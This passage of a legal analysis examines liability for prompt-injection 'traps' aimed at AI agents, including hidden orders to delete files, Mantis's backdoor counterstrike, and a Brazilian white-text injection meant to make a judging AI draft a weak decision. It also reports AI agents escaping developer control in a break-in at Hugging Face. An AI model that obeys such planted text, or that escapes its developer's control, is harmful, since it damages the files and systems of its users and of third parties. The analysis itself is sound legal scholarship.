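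The Act's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A shopping site therefore can't rely on the Act to trap a customer's agent just because the site's terms forbid agents.

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force under the latest in a series of temporary renewals, and it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it again. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, and again for several days after a temporary renewal ran out on 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long-term renewal is held up in the Senate, where the committee chairman, Rand Paul, insists that it include a provision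 on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

If the Act expired, a company with a context bomb in its own account would lose a useful argument, but the expiry alone would not make the trap illegal. The company would have to rely on the CFAA's own limits, such as the requirement of damage.

### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Someone who puts a trap on a public page can't choose which countries' agents will read it, so more than one country's law may apply. The main European offences resemble the American one but differ in the state of mind they require.

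| Law | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intending to impair a computer, program or data or being reckless about it |
| EU Directive 2013/40, articles 4 and 5 | Seriously hindering a system, or deleting, damaging or altering data, without right | Intent |
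| German Criminal Code, section 303a | Unlawfully deleting, suppressing, altering or making data unusable | Intent, which includes accepting a result one foresees as possible |
| German Criminal Code, section 303b | Seriously disrupting data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else | The same, though one version also requires an intention to cause a disadvantage |

British law leaves the least room for Khanna's gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act, an act is unauthorised if the person who does or causes it has no right to decide what happens on the computer and no consent from anyone who has that right. Doing an act includes causing one, so it matters little that the agent, rather than the person who set the trap, ran the command.

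By the reasoning of a 2006 English ruling, a user who sends an agent to a web page consents to receiving the page but not to receiving an order to wipe the user's disk, so a trap-setter couldn't use that consent to defend such an order. The case concerned a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The court held that people who can receive email normally consent to receiving it, but that this consent doesn't cover emails meant to disrupt their system.

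The EU directive requires the member states it binds to have certain offences in their own law, but allows them to leave out minor cases. A planted word or a few minutes' delay would almost certainly be minor. A member state may go further, and Germany's section 303a has no explicit exception for small alterations. Read literally, it might even cover systemd's trap, which makes an agent change the README in the contributor's copy of the project. The maintainers could answer that the agent was following instructions the project had openly published for contributors.

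German law lets somebody under attack do more in their own defence. Section 32 of the Criminal Code justifies whatever is necessary to repel a present and unlawful attack, including an attack on property, and usually doesn't require the defender to weigh the attacker's loss against their own. This could help a company that had to disrupt a burglar's computer to stop a break-in. The section justifies harm only to the attacker, so it would not justify the loss of a student's files.

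### When the trap fails

Agents usually ignore such text, so a trap-setter may never damage anything. In the United States, however, an attempt is also a crime under section 1030(b), with the same maximum sentence as the completed offence, so an agent's refusal does not excuse the trap-setter. Prosecutors must generally prove that the defendant intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Publishing a trap is more than a first step, because the trap-setter then only has to wait.

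The EU directive requires member states to punish attempts at both of its offences, and Germany does so under both sections. In Britain, a prosecutor may not need to charge an attempt, because section 3 doesn't require actual impairment. A package that prints a hidden order has already done something on the user's computer, so the offence may be complete even if the agent doesn't follow the order.

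A maintainer who never expected the trap to work, as Link says of himself, would therefore have a stronger defence in some countries than in others. An American jury that believed this would have to acquit, since the maintainer would not have intended to cause damage. A British jury could convict if the maintainer had seen a risk that some agent would obey and had unreasonably taken that risk. A German court would ask whether the maintainer had accepted that possibility or had seriously trusted that no agent would obey.

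Even if a trap deletes nothing, a company that finds in its logs an instruction to delete files may have to pay its security team to check whether anything is missing. The CFAA's definition of loss includes the cost of assessing damage, so this expense alone might reach the $5,000 threshold. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that courts disagree on whether there can be a loss without an interruption of service.

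On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, punished two lawyers for an unsuccessful prompt injection. They had used white text on the white background of a petition to instruct any AI system reading it to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions, detected and blocked the text. The court fined the lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), a tenth of the value of the case, and referred them to the bar association. As Bush and Gray recount, it held that they had breached their duties as soon as they inserted the command, "regardless of whether it achieved its result".

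The court punished this as misconduct in litigation, not as a computer crime. A site owner does not owe a stranger's agent the good faith that lawyers owe a court. The lawyers were also seeking an advantage in their case rather than protecting anything. A charge of damaging data would have been difficult too, because if Galileu had obeyed, it would probably have written a worse draft but left every file in place.

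## What the hack-back debate adds

In a hack-back, the victim of an intrusion acts on computers that belong to someone else. American law gives a company no clear right to enter an intruder's computer, even while the intruder is still inside the company's own. Security lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether the law should grant that right.

Mantis's designers describe its counterstrike as hack-back. Most other trap-setters would say they aren't hacking back, because they only put text in their own content and the agent acts on it. If they are right, the objections to hack-back don't apply to them.

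### From decoys to counterattacks

In 1999, someone tried to knock the World Trade Organization's servers offline by flooding them with traffic. Conxion, which hosted the servers, traced the traffic and sent it back, flooding the sender's server instead. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, describes this as perhaps the first widely known case of a private company using active defence. The Center had brought together former officials, lawyers and people from security companies to look for a position between doing nothing and hacking back.

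They ranked defensive measures by impact and risk. The mildest include honeypots, which are decoy servers that let a defender watch an intruder at work, and tarpits like the one in Mantis. Beacons, which are pieces of code or links hidden in a file, rank in the middle. One kind only alerts the owner when somebody takes the file. The other reports back on the computers the stolen file passes through, which can help identify the thief.

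The riskiest measures include "white-hat ransomware", which encrypts files on a third party's computer that stolen data is passing through. The third party gets the files back by returning the data. Another is the "rescue mission", in which the victim breaks into the thief's network to recover the stolen data. The Center says rescue missions rarely work, and it thinks companies should use the riskiest measures only in close cooperation with the government. It calls destroying or disrupting outside systems without authorisation offensive, and leaves it off the scale.

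The ranking depends partly on where a measure takes effect. A purely passive defence, such as a firewall, affects only the defender's own network. An offensive measure is used outside that network to coerce someone, inflict losses, weaken an opponent or obtain protected information. For measures in between, the Center also considers the defender's aim.

### Baker, Kerr and Volokh

In 2012, Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, and Orin Kerr debated hack-back on a blog founded by the law professor Eugene Volokh. *The Hackback Debate*, by Baker, Kerr and Volokh, collects their posts and an earlier exchange between Kerr and Volokh.

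Baker began with flaws that student interns at a security company had found in remote access tools, the programs intruders use to control computers they have broken into. A victim could exploit those flaws to trace an intruder back to their own machine, much as Mantis exploits a flaw in the attacker's agent. Baker doubted that the government had enough skilled people to do this for every large company, or that companies would want officials watching their networks. He did not want to wreck the intruder's machine, because it was far more useful as a source of information.

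Baker's legal argument depends on the word "authorization", which the CFAA uses but never defines. The statute does refer to information that a person is "entitled" to obtain, and two people can be entitled to different things in the same place. *The Legality of Counterhacking* gives the example of a demonstrator and a police officer on the National Mall in Washington. Both may be there, but the demonstrator may not hit the officer. Similarly, a company might be entitled to retrieve its stolen files from a thief's server but not to do anything else there.

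Kerr replied that trespass law is stricter than Baker supposed. Someone who breaks into a house to fetch his own belongings is still a trespasser, even if he isn't a burglar. Rescuers who enter without permission need a specific defence, such as necessity, and it is unclear whether federal criminal law has a general necessity defence. The Justice Department also considers hack-back illegal, according to the Federalist Society's *Cybersecurity and "Hacking Back"*. The gates test that the Supreme Court adopted nine years later also supports Kerr's position, since a thief's server is behind a gate and the victim doesn't have the password.

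Volokh argued that the CFAA's silence need not rule out defence of property, since courts allow self-defence under the federal assault statute, which doesn't mention it either. Kerr found only about 30 federal criminal cases that discussed defence of property, nearly all of them about assaults. He also pointed out that the Model Penal Code's rule on defence of property covers only land and movable objects. Volokh answered that another section of the Code, 3.10, generally excuses interference with property where tort law would.

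Section 3.10 fits a trap that damages files better than a rule about force against a person does. But a court applying it would have to go back to the tort rules on protecting property, and jqwik's deletion instruction is hard to justify under those rules.

Baker's argument helps trap-setters even less, because it depends on the victim's right to stolen data. The programmers who ran jqwik had stolen nothing from Johannes Link. A site has a better complaint against a crawler that copied its articles, but Baker did not think all copying justified a counterattack. He suggested that courts could treat the copying of 99-cent songs differently from a campaign to break into every network in the country.

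### The bill that would have allowed it

Kerr accepted that Congress might reasonably permit some hack-back. Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema proposed doing so in the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* in October 2017. They argued that existing law barely deterred criminals, since the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 cases of computer fraud in 2015.

The bill would first have exempted beacons from the CFAA. A defender could put code in a file to report the location of an intruder who took it. The code could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the intruder's computer or intentionally open a backdoor into it.

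The bill would also have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence to prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to gather information in order to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing intrusion or learn how the attacker worked. The defence would not have covered anyone who intentionally destroyed other people's data, recklessly caused injury or serious financial loss, or threatened public health or safety.

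Attackers often work through an intermediary, a computer that belongs to somebody else. On that computer, a defender could do only the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack, and could not intentionally gain intrusive remote access. An American whom a defender targeted could still sue for compensation.

Before acting, the defender would have had to tell an FBI task force what had happened, who the target was, and how it would preserve evidence and avoid damaging intermediaries. It would then have had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, though it would not have needed the FBI's approval. A voluntary two-year pilot would have let companies ask for advice on their plans beforehand. The legal defence would also have expired after two years.

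In June 2019, Graves introduced an almost identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), with 15 co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB3270* shows that it went to a subcommittee on crime later that month and died there. Neither version became law, and Congress gave no official reason.

The bill had obvious weaknesses. Its sponsors wanted only defenders who were confident of their attacker's identity to use it, yet it also let defenders act to discover that identity. A company could also follow every rule and still be sued at home or prosecuted abroad. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* criticizes Congress for never deciding, in forty years of legislating on computer security, whether a victim may interrupt a theft in progress.

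Text in a decoy file that made an intruding agent report its location might have qualified for the bill's beacon exemption. Mantis's counterstrike could not have qualified, because it opens a backdoor, and it would also have had trouble meeting the notice requirement, because it runs automatically. Although the bill was written to legalise hack-back, it would not have protected Link's trap, because he was not the victim of an intrusion.

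### Hacking on the government's behalf

Later proposals have relied on government licences. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would revive letters of marque, which once licensed private shipowners to attack enemy vessels. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025) says licensed operators would pursue foreign criminals who target Americans. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, Uren (2025) predicted that the bill would not pass as written but liked the idea of private hacking in some circumstances.

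In his March 2026 cyber strategy, President Trump promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. On 12 August he signed a memorandum to set this up, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

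Under the memorandum, vetted companies may spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems, but only on behalf of the government and under its control. A director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

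The programme has had a slow start. In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not settled how to pay or protect companies. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at the largest companies to stay out while the legal and operational risks remain poorly defined. The think tank CSIS is more hopeful in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, and recommends a list of permitted targets and temporary legal protection for companies that join.

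The memorandum gives victims no right to strike back themselves, so it does not authorize a trap like the counterstrike. A company whose decoy catches an intruder's agent can instead pass what it learns to a participating company, which can then propose an operation to the government.

Broeders (2021) describes private active defence as a recurring subject of American debate. France has opposed it more firmly, and in 2018 launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, whose supporters agree to take steps to prevent private hack-back. Even if Congress allowed hack-back, that would not make it legal in another country.

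### Hitting the wrong computer

Kerr's main practical objection to hack-back is that victims seldom know who attacked them. An attacker at computer A can go through B and C to reach D. The victim at D sees only C, so a counterattack hits an uninvolved person's computer.

A trap partly avoids this problem. Its text travels back through C and B to the model like any other reply, and any command it prompts will run wherever the agent runs its commands. Baker hoped flaws in remote access tools would allow something similar, and called the chance to reach the attacker's own machine "the Holy Grail of attribution".

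But the command may still run on somebody else's machine if the agent is working through a computer it has already taken over. The agent might also belong to a security tester, or to a company that has lost control of it, as happened to OpenAI in July.

Kerr also warned of "bankshot" attacks, in which a wrongdoer routes an attack through a computer he wants to harm and waits for the victims to strike back at it. AI agents could make this easier. An attacker might plant a prompt injection on a web page that sends a rival company's agent to break into a server protected by Mantis. The counterstrike would then give the server's owner control of the rival's computer, even though the rival had only let its agent read the page.

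Volokh was sympathetic to self-defence online but worried about hijacked computers. A defender could unknowingly put lives at risk by disabling one that belonged to a hospital, an airport or an emergency call centre. Baker replied that the owner of a hijacked computer has already lost control of it to the attacker, so a victim who looks around inside it does little further harm. The computer may also hold evidence about hundreds of other victims, who could then be warned.

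This is a good argument for looking around a computer, but it doesn't justify deleting files or shutting the computer down. It is weaker for AI agents, because many agents that encounter a trap are working for the computer's owner. If a trap makes an engineer's agent open a backdoor on the engineer's laptop, the engineer loses privacy and control that no attacker had yet taken.

### Retaliation and punishment

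Hack-back can also start a feud. Kerr imagined someone who dislikes two businesses and attacks one in a way that makes the other look responsible. The attacked business strikes back at the other, which defends itself, and they keep attacking each other.

A stopping trap is unlikely to provoke retaliation, because the intruder finds only that the agent has stopped. The counterstrike gives him far more reason to retaliate. CSIS reports that companies worry about revenge against their staff, particularly from drug cartels. The intruder may also have government backing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, notes how hard it is to separate criminal hackers from the state in Russia. CSIS thinks sorting criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, but Mantis strikes without checking first.

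Critics often call hack-back vigilantism. Volokh thought this unfair, since American law has always let people use reasonable force to stop an attack on their property, though not to punish the attacker. A context bomb that halts an intruder's agent counts as defense, but a trap that then wipes the intruder's disk counts as punishment.

A trap that told an intruding agent to delete only the files it had just stolen would be harder to classify. It comes closer to defence of property than any other damaging trap, and the 2017 bill excluded only the destruction of data that did not belong to the victim. But it would work poorly if the thief had another copy, and an agent confused enough to obey might delete the wrong files.

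Another of Baker's answers to the charge of vigilantism was that the government could set rules for private defenders and discipline those who broke them, as it does with private investigators. Nobody licenses or supervises people who write traps for AI agents.

### Passive text or remote action?

A trap is arguably passive because its author puts words in his own file and waits. He doesn't search for anyone's computer, guess a password or send anything to a visitor who hasn't asked for it. The agent comes to him, and its operator could have limited what the agent could do. A honeypot works the same way, and the Center considers it one of the safest defences.

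The case against booby traps is that the harm occurs outside the defender's network. Conxion didn't pick its target either, and it only sent back the attacker's own traffic, but that was still a counterattack. Beacons are an even closer comparison, because the thief himself copies the file to his own computer. Yet the Center does not count a beacon as passive, and the sponsors of the 2017 bill thought defenders needed an exemption to use one. If a file that only reports its location can count as acting outside the defender's network, text that gets an agent to delete files there certainly does.

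Pasquini and colleagues also class the counterstrike as active defence and describe the attacker's agent as the "attack vector", even though the text stays on the defender's server until the agent breaks into a decoy.

The second case is stronger for some traps than for others, depending on which of the agent's powers the trap uses. A context bomb uses none, because the model reads the text and stops. A maze of pages uses only the agent's power to request another page from the trap-setter's own server. Link's order would have used the agent's power to delete files on the user's computer, and the counterstrike uses its power to run commands there. In those two traps, the trap-setter acts remotely through the agent. Link would have been deleting the user's tests almost as directly as if he had logged in to do it.

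By this standard, systemd's trap is also active, because it makes the agent edit a file on the contributor's computer. But the objections to hack-back hardly apply to it. If it affects the wrong person, that person only has to delete a note, and a line in a README is unlikely to provoke retaliation. An active trap therefore deserves closer examination, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Beacons, marks and the two modes of Mantis

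A marking trap resembles the milder kind of beacon, since both alert their owner that something has happened. NetworkManager's obscure word appears in a message that the contributor chose to send and can read first. It gives the maintainers no information about the contributor's computer. ICML's hidden phrases were harder to spot, but they too appeared only in a review that the reviewer had submitted.

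A trap that makes the agent report on its operator is more like the second kind of beacon. One reader of Schneier on Security suggested text that would get an attacker's agent to email the FBI everything it could find about the people running it. Identifying attackers for the police is a better purpose than revenge, and it was one of the aims of the 2017 bill. But beacons usually collect technical details such as internet addresses. An agent with access to someone's email and documents could send far more, and if it had reached the decoy by mistake, the police would receive an innocent person's private files.

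The table compares the Center's measures with the nearest traps for AI agents.

| Measure | Where it takes effect | Nearest trap |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot or tarpit | Mostly the defender's network | Tracebit's decoy password; Mantis's tarpit |
| Beacon that alerts the owner | The defender learns that someone took a file | NetworkManager's obscure word |
| Beacon that reports on other computers | The computers the file passes through | Text that makes an agent report on its operator |
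| Rescue mission | The thief's network | Mantis's counterstrike, if the defender only recovers stolen files |
| Hacking back | Someone else's computer | Mantis's counterstrike in its other uses; jqwik's deletion order |

Pasquini and colleagues call Mantis's tarpit passive, and its fake folders are on the defender's own machine. But they designed it partly to cause the attacker economic losses, and the Center classes imposing costs outside one's own network as offensive. A defender who holds an intruder there until somebody can respond is using it as an ordinary tarpit. If he leaves it running just to drive up the intruder's bill, he penalizes whoever owns the account, who may not be the intruder.

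## Who pays when a trap does harm

Suppose a free software library prints a hidden instruction for AI agents to delete the project they are working on. A small firm's coding agent reads it and wipes the firm's files. This costs the firm $40,000: $25,000 to rebuild the files, $5,000 to find out what happened, and $10,000 in lost income because it finishes a job late.

The case is invented, but jqwik 1.10.0 could have led to one like it. The firm might sue the maintainer who wrote the line, the agent's developer, or the registry that distributed the library. Each may reply that the firm should never have let an agent delete its work. In the United States, such disputes mostly fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which varies by state. California is a useful example because it has a statute on harm caused by AI, and its courts are hearing two lawsuits over agents that escaped their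 developer's control.

### What the maintainer meant to do

Someone harmed by a trap could sue the maintainer for trespass to chattels, which means deliberately interfering with somebody's movable property. Intel lost such a case against Hamidi because his emails had not harmed its computers, and the time its employees spent on the emails did not count as harm to them. That rule would protect a maintainer whose trap only adds an odd word or wastes a few minutes, but not one whose trap wipes a firm's files.

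Conversion is a more serious wrong, in which the defendant interferes with property so badly that he must pay its full value. Courts long confined it to things people can touch. In Thyroff v. Nationwide (2007), New York's highest court extended it to electronic records, after an insurance company took back a computer it had leased to a salesman and kept the data he had stored on it. Courts elsewhere differ on how far to extend it. The firm could also try to sue under the CFAA, since its loss is well above the statute's $5,000 minimum.

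All these claims require intent. In American tort law, a person intends a result if he wants it or knows it is almost certain to happen. The maintainer may answer, as Johannes Link has, that he never expected the line to work. That is not enough by itself, because someone who shoots at a distant person intends to hit them even if he will probably miss. The maintainer has to persuade the court that he did not want agents to obey, and both the line's wording and his decision to hide it count against him.

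The firm would find it harder to prove intent from near-certainty alone. If 1,000 agents read the line and each has a 1% chance of obeying, about ten will probably obey, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. But courts do not usually treat such statistical knowledge as intent. For example, a company that builds skyscrapers does not intend to injure anyone, even though it knows that somebody will probably get hurt over the years.

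If the firm can't prove intent, it can claim negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the maintainer should have expected 500 agents to read the line, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $40,000 loss. The expected loss is $20,000. A polite request to stay away would have cost him nothing, so printing the order instead was careless.

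The economic loss rule limits negligence claims but mostly doesn't affect claims for deliberate harm. Under this rule, people generally can't recover money they lose through a stranger's carelessness unless it also injures them or damages their property. A gas leak near Los Angeles that began in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost much of their trade. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company.

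The firm must therefore show that deleting its files damaged property. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose, often in disputes over insurance policies that cover "tangible property". If the files count, the firm can claim the cost of rebuilding them and the income it lost because of the deletion. Otherwise, it may get nothing for the maintainer's carelessness.

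### Disclaimers and insurance

The maintainer would also point to the library's licence, which, like jqwik's, might make users accept the risk of losing data. But section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents anyone from using a contract to escape responsibility for wilfully injuring another person's property. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit the damages for such an injury either. German law also forbids agreeing in advance to exclude liability for deliberate harm. If a "no warranty" clause did cover deliberate harm, the author of a virus could avoid liability by releasing it under an open-source licence.

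The clause is more useful against a negligence claim, because businesses can usually agree to bear the risk of each other's ordinary mistakes. But a firm that received the library inside another package may never have seen the licence, and could argue that it never agreed to its terms.

Proving intent can also make damages harder to collect. A volunteer maintainer may have little money, and California law bars liability insurers from paying for harm that a policyholder causes wilfully. The firm could win a judgment for $40,000 and collect almost none of it, so it has good reason to look for a richer defendant.

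### Whether the agent's decision breaks the chain

The maintainer might argue that he caused nothing, because the agent decided to delete the files. Scott v. Shepherd (1773) raised a similar question. Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded English market, two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court still held Shepherd liable.

Under modern American law, a later act normally does not free a defendant from liability if the risk of that act is what made his conduct wrongful. The line was dangerous only because an agent might obey it, so the agent's obedience would not normally free the person who wrote it. Someone who intentionally causes harm is also liable even if the harm was unlikely.

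A human decision could change who is liable. Suppose the agent asks permission to delete the files, and an engineer clicks "yes". If the engineer thinks the agent is clearing out temporary files, the maintainer's trick is still a cause of the deletion. If the agent has explained that the instruction came from a stranger's text and the engineer approves the deletion anyway, that informed choice probably breaks the chain of causation. The agent might also do far more than the planted instruction required, for example by using a password it found to wipe the firm's website. Courts hold deliberate wrongdoers responsible for more remote consequences than they do careless ones, but they would still have to decide whether the loss of the website was too remote.

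The firm must also prove that the line caused the deletion, since agents sometimes delete files by mistake. The agent's log might show it reading the line and then stating what it would do. Without a log, the firm could run the same agent repeatedly on copies of the project. If the agent wiped 8 of 20 copies that contained the line and none of 20 that did not, a court would have good reason to conclude that the line caused the deletion. In a civil claim, the firm only has to show that this is more likely than not. But the agent's developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone runs the test.

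California bars some defendants from making one version of the maintainer's argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

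It is unclear whether this rule binds the maintainer. He neither developed nor modified the firm's agent, though the firm could argue that he used it, since he got it to do what he wanted. Either way, he would probably lose under the ordinary rules on causation.

### The firm's own carelessness

The California Legislature's *AB 316* summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought it on themselves. Under this approach, called comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the blame, and the victim's compensation falls by the victim's share. In most states, a victim who bears more than half of the blame gets nothing, but California has no such cut-off.

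The firm let its agent delete files without asking, and had no recent backup. Bush and Gray, like David C, advise companies to limit what a compromised tool can do, and a jury might use such advice to decide what ordinary care requires. They also warn that insurers may exclude incidents involving AI if a company has no documented risk assessment. A careless firm could therefore recover less from the maintainer, and its own insurance might not cover the difference.

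The firm would deserve less blame for not reading the library's output if the line erased itself from the screen, as jqwik's did. It would be much more at fault if its agent had reported a suspicious instruction and nobody had read the report.

All this may be irrelevant if the maintainer acted deliberately. California courts generally do not let someone who harms another on purpose pay less because the victim was careless. The firm still could not recover losses it knowingly allowed to grow, for example by leaving the agent running after noticing the deletions.

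### When the agent harms somebody else

Suppose the firm's computer also held a client's files, and the agent deleted those too. The client had no say in what the agent was allowed to do. The client could sue the maintainer, but would probably start with the firm it had hired.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, treat an AI system as an agent that acts on people's behalf and creates risks, but has no intentions for a court to examine. They therefore place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use it, and argue that courts should judge them by an objective standard, usually reasonable care. In their view, nobody should generally owe less care for replacing a human agent with an AI system.

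The client's case could depend on whether a court treats an AI agent like an employee or as only a tool. Employers must normally pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A human programmer who deleted a client's files because he followed an instruction in a log would be careless, so the firm would pay. If a court treats the agent as only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case about computer access, the firm might avoid paying by showing that it chose a good agent and set it up sensibly. Ayres and Balkin's rule is fairer to the client, who would otherwise lose protection just because the firm had replaced a programmer with an agent.

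They also suggest that the law should, where necessary, presume that an AI system intends the foreseeable results of its actions. That works less well here, because it would treat the agent as having meant to destroy the client's files even though a stranger had tricked it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would instead weigh a set of factors to decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they would attribute that conduct to people or institutions, such as developers and users, without making the system a legal person. Neither theory is needed in the maintainer's case, because he has intentions of his own.

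Under California's new rule, the firm can't defend itself against its client's claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can still present evidence that the maintainer was at fault. If the firm has to pay the client, it can try to recover some or all of the money from the maintainer.

### Whether the developer should have prevented it

The agent's developer probably has the most money, and it knew that strangers try to plant instructions. Khanna argues that developers may therefore owe their users a duty to guard against prompt injection. He cites as precedent a 2003 settlement between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, and the clothing company Guess. The FTC had accused Guess of leaving customers' credit card numbers on its website open to SQL injection, a well-known attack, despite promising that it kept such data secure. Guess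 agreed to set up a security programme and have outsiders check it.

The settlement is a weak precedent for the firm. It bound only Guess, and no court ruled on whether the company owed its customers compensation. The FTC's case also rested on a false promise about security, and SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, is completely preventable. The Guess case would be most useful against a developer that advertised its agent as safe and didn't fix a known flaw.

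The firm could also claim that the agent was a defective product. American courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Ayres and Balkin think this test suits AI better than comparing a model with a careless person. The firm could argue that the agent should have kept, for a few days, a copy of everything it deleted, without having to show that the developer could have built a model immune to injection. The copies would have taken up some disk space and saved the firm most of the $25,000 it spent on rebuilding.

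A warning that agents sometimes obey hidden text would help the developer, but Ayres and Balkin think a warning does not excuse careless design. They would also divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to a system, according to what each does. One company may have trained the model to distrust outside instructions, while another decided whether the coding tool should ask before it deletes anything.

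American law on defective AI is unsettled. The law firm Foley thinks failure to test a model against injection might create liability under negligence or product law, or only under laws not yet passed. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that includes negligence and strict liability claims (strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness), but the suit concerns a chatbot, not an agent that deleted files. The economic loss rule may also limit a product claim if the files don't count as property.

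The firm's contract with the developer may matter more than any of this. Software companies often limit what they owe a business customer to about a year's fees. If the firm pays $200 a month and a court enforces such a limit, the firm can recover at most $2,400 from the developer.

### The registry that distributed the library

Programmers usually download libraries from a registry, a website that hosts libraries by many authors. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's information. In Diep v. Apple, a user who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app sued Apple for letting the app into the App Store. A federal court in California held that section 230 barred the negligence claim, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2024. A registry that distributed a trapped library could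 make a similar argument.

American courts have often applied this protection to services that knew about the harmful material, so the registry might owe the firm nothing even if it had ignored a complaint. European law gives victims more help, because under the Digital Services Act a host that learns of illegal content loses its protection unless it acts quickly to remove it. The firm should therefore report the library as soon as it finds the line, which would also help the library's other users.

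Section 230 does not protect the maintainer, because he wrote the line himself. But it could protect the owner of a discussion site if a member posted a trap in a comment.

### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under rules from 1985. It expressly treats software as a product, even if people use it only through the internet. But its preamble excludes information and mere source code, so a trap on a web page is outside the directive.

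A library that runs on the user's computer is probably a product under the directive, but the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer maintainer would owe nothing under it, although victims could still sue the maintainer under national laws on deliberate or careless harm. A company that builds the free library into something it sells can be liable for the library's defects.

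The developer of a commercial coding agent gets no such exemption. Its agent is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider foreseeable use and the effects of other products people are likely to use with it. Under the preamble, a warning can't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

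The developer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the maintainer, because the directive rules this out when a third party's act and a defect together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but developers have known about prompt injection for years. The developer could pay less if the victim had been careless, for example by not installing a security update. A contract clause limiting its liability would not protect it.

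The small firm would still get nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. If the line instead made a hobbyist's agent erase family photographs, and a specialist charged €3,000 to recover them, the hobbyist could claim that amount from the agent's developer. If a free backup existed, there might be no financial loss to claim.

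The directive would also make the hobbyist's case easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agent's logs. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but too technically complex for the claimant to prove.

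### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing in court how far a developer is responsible for its agents' behaviour, though the case doesn't involve a trap. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state sued on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. It wants an injunction, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

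The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If the court agrees that a developer should foresee its agents breaking out of a test, the small firm could more easily argue that its agent's developer should have foreseen a planted instruction.

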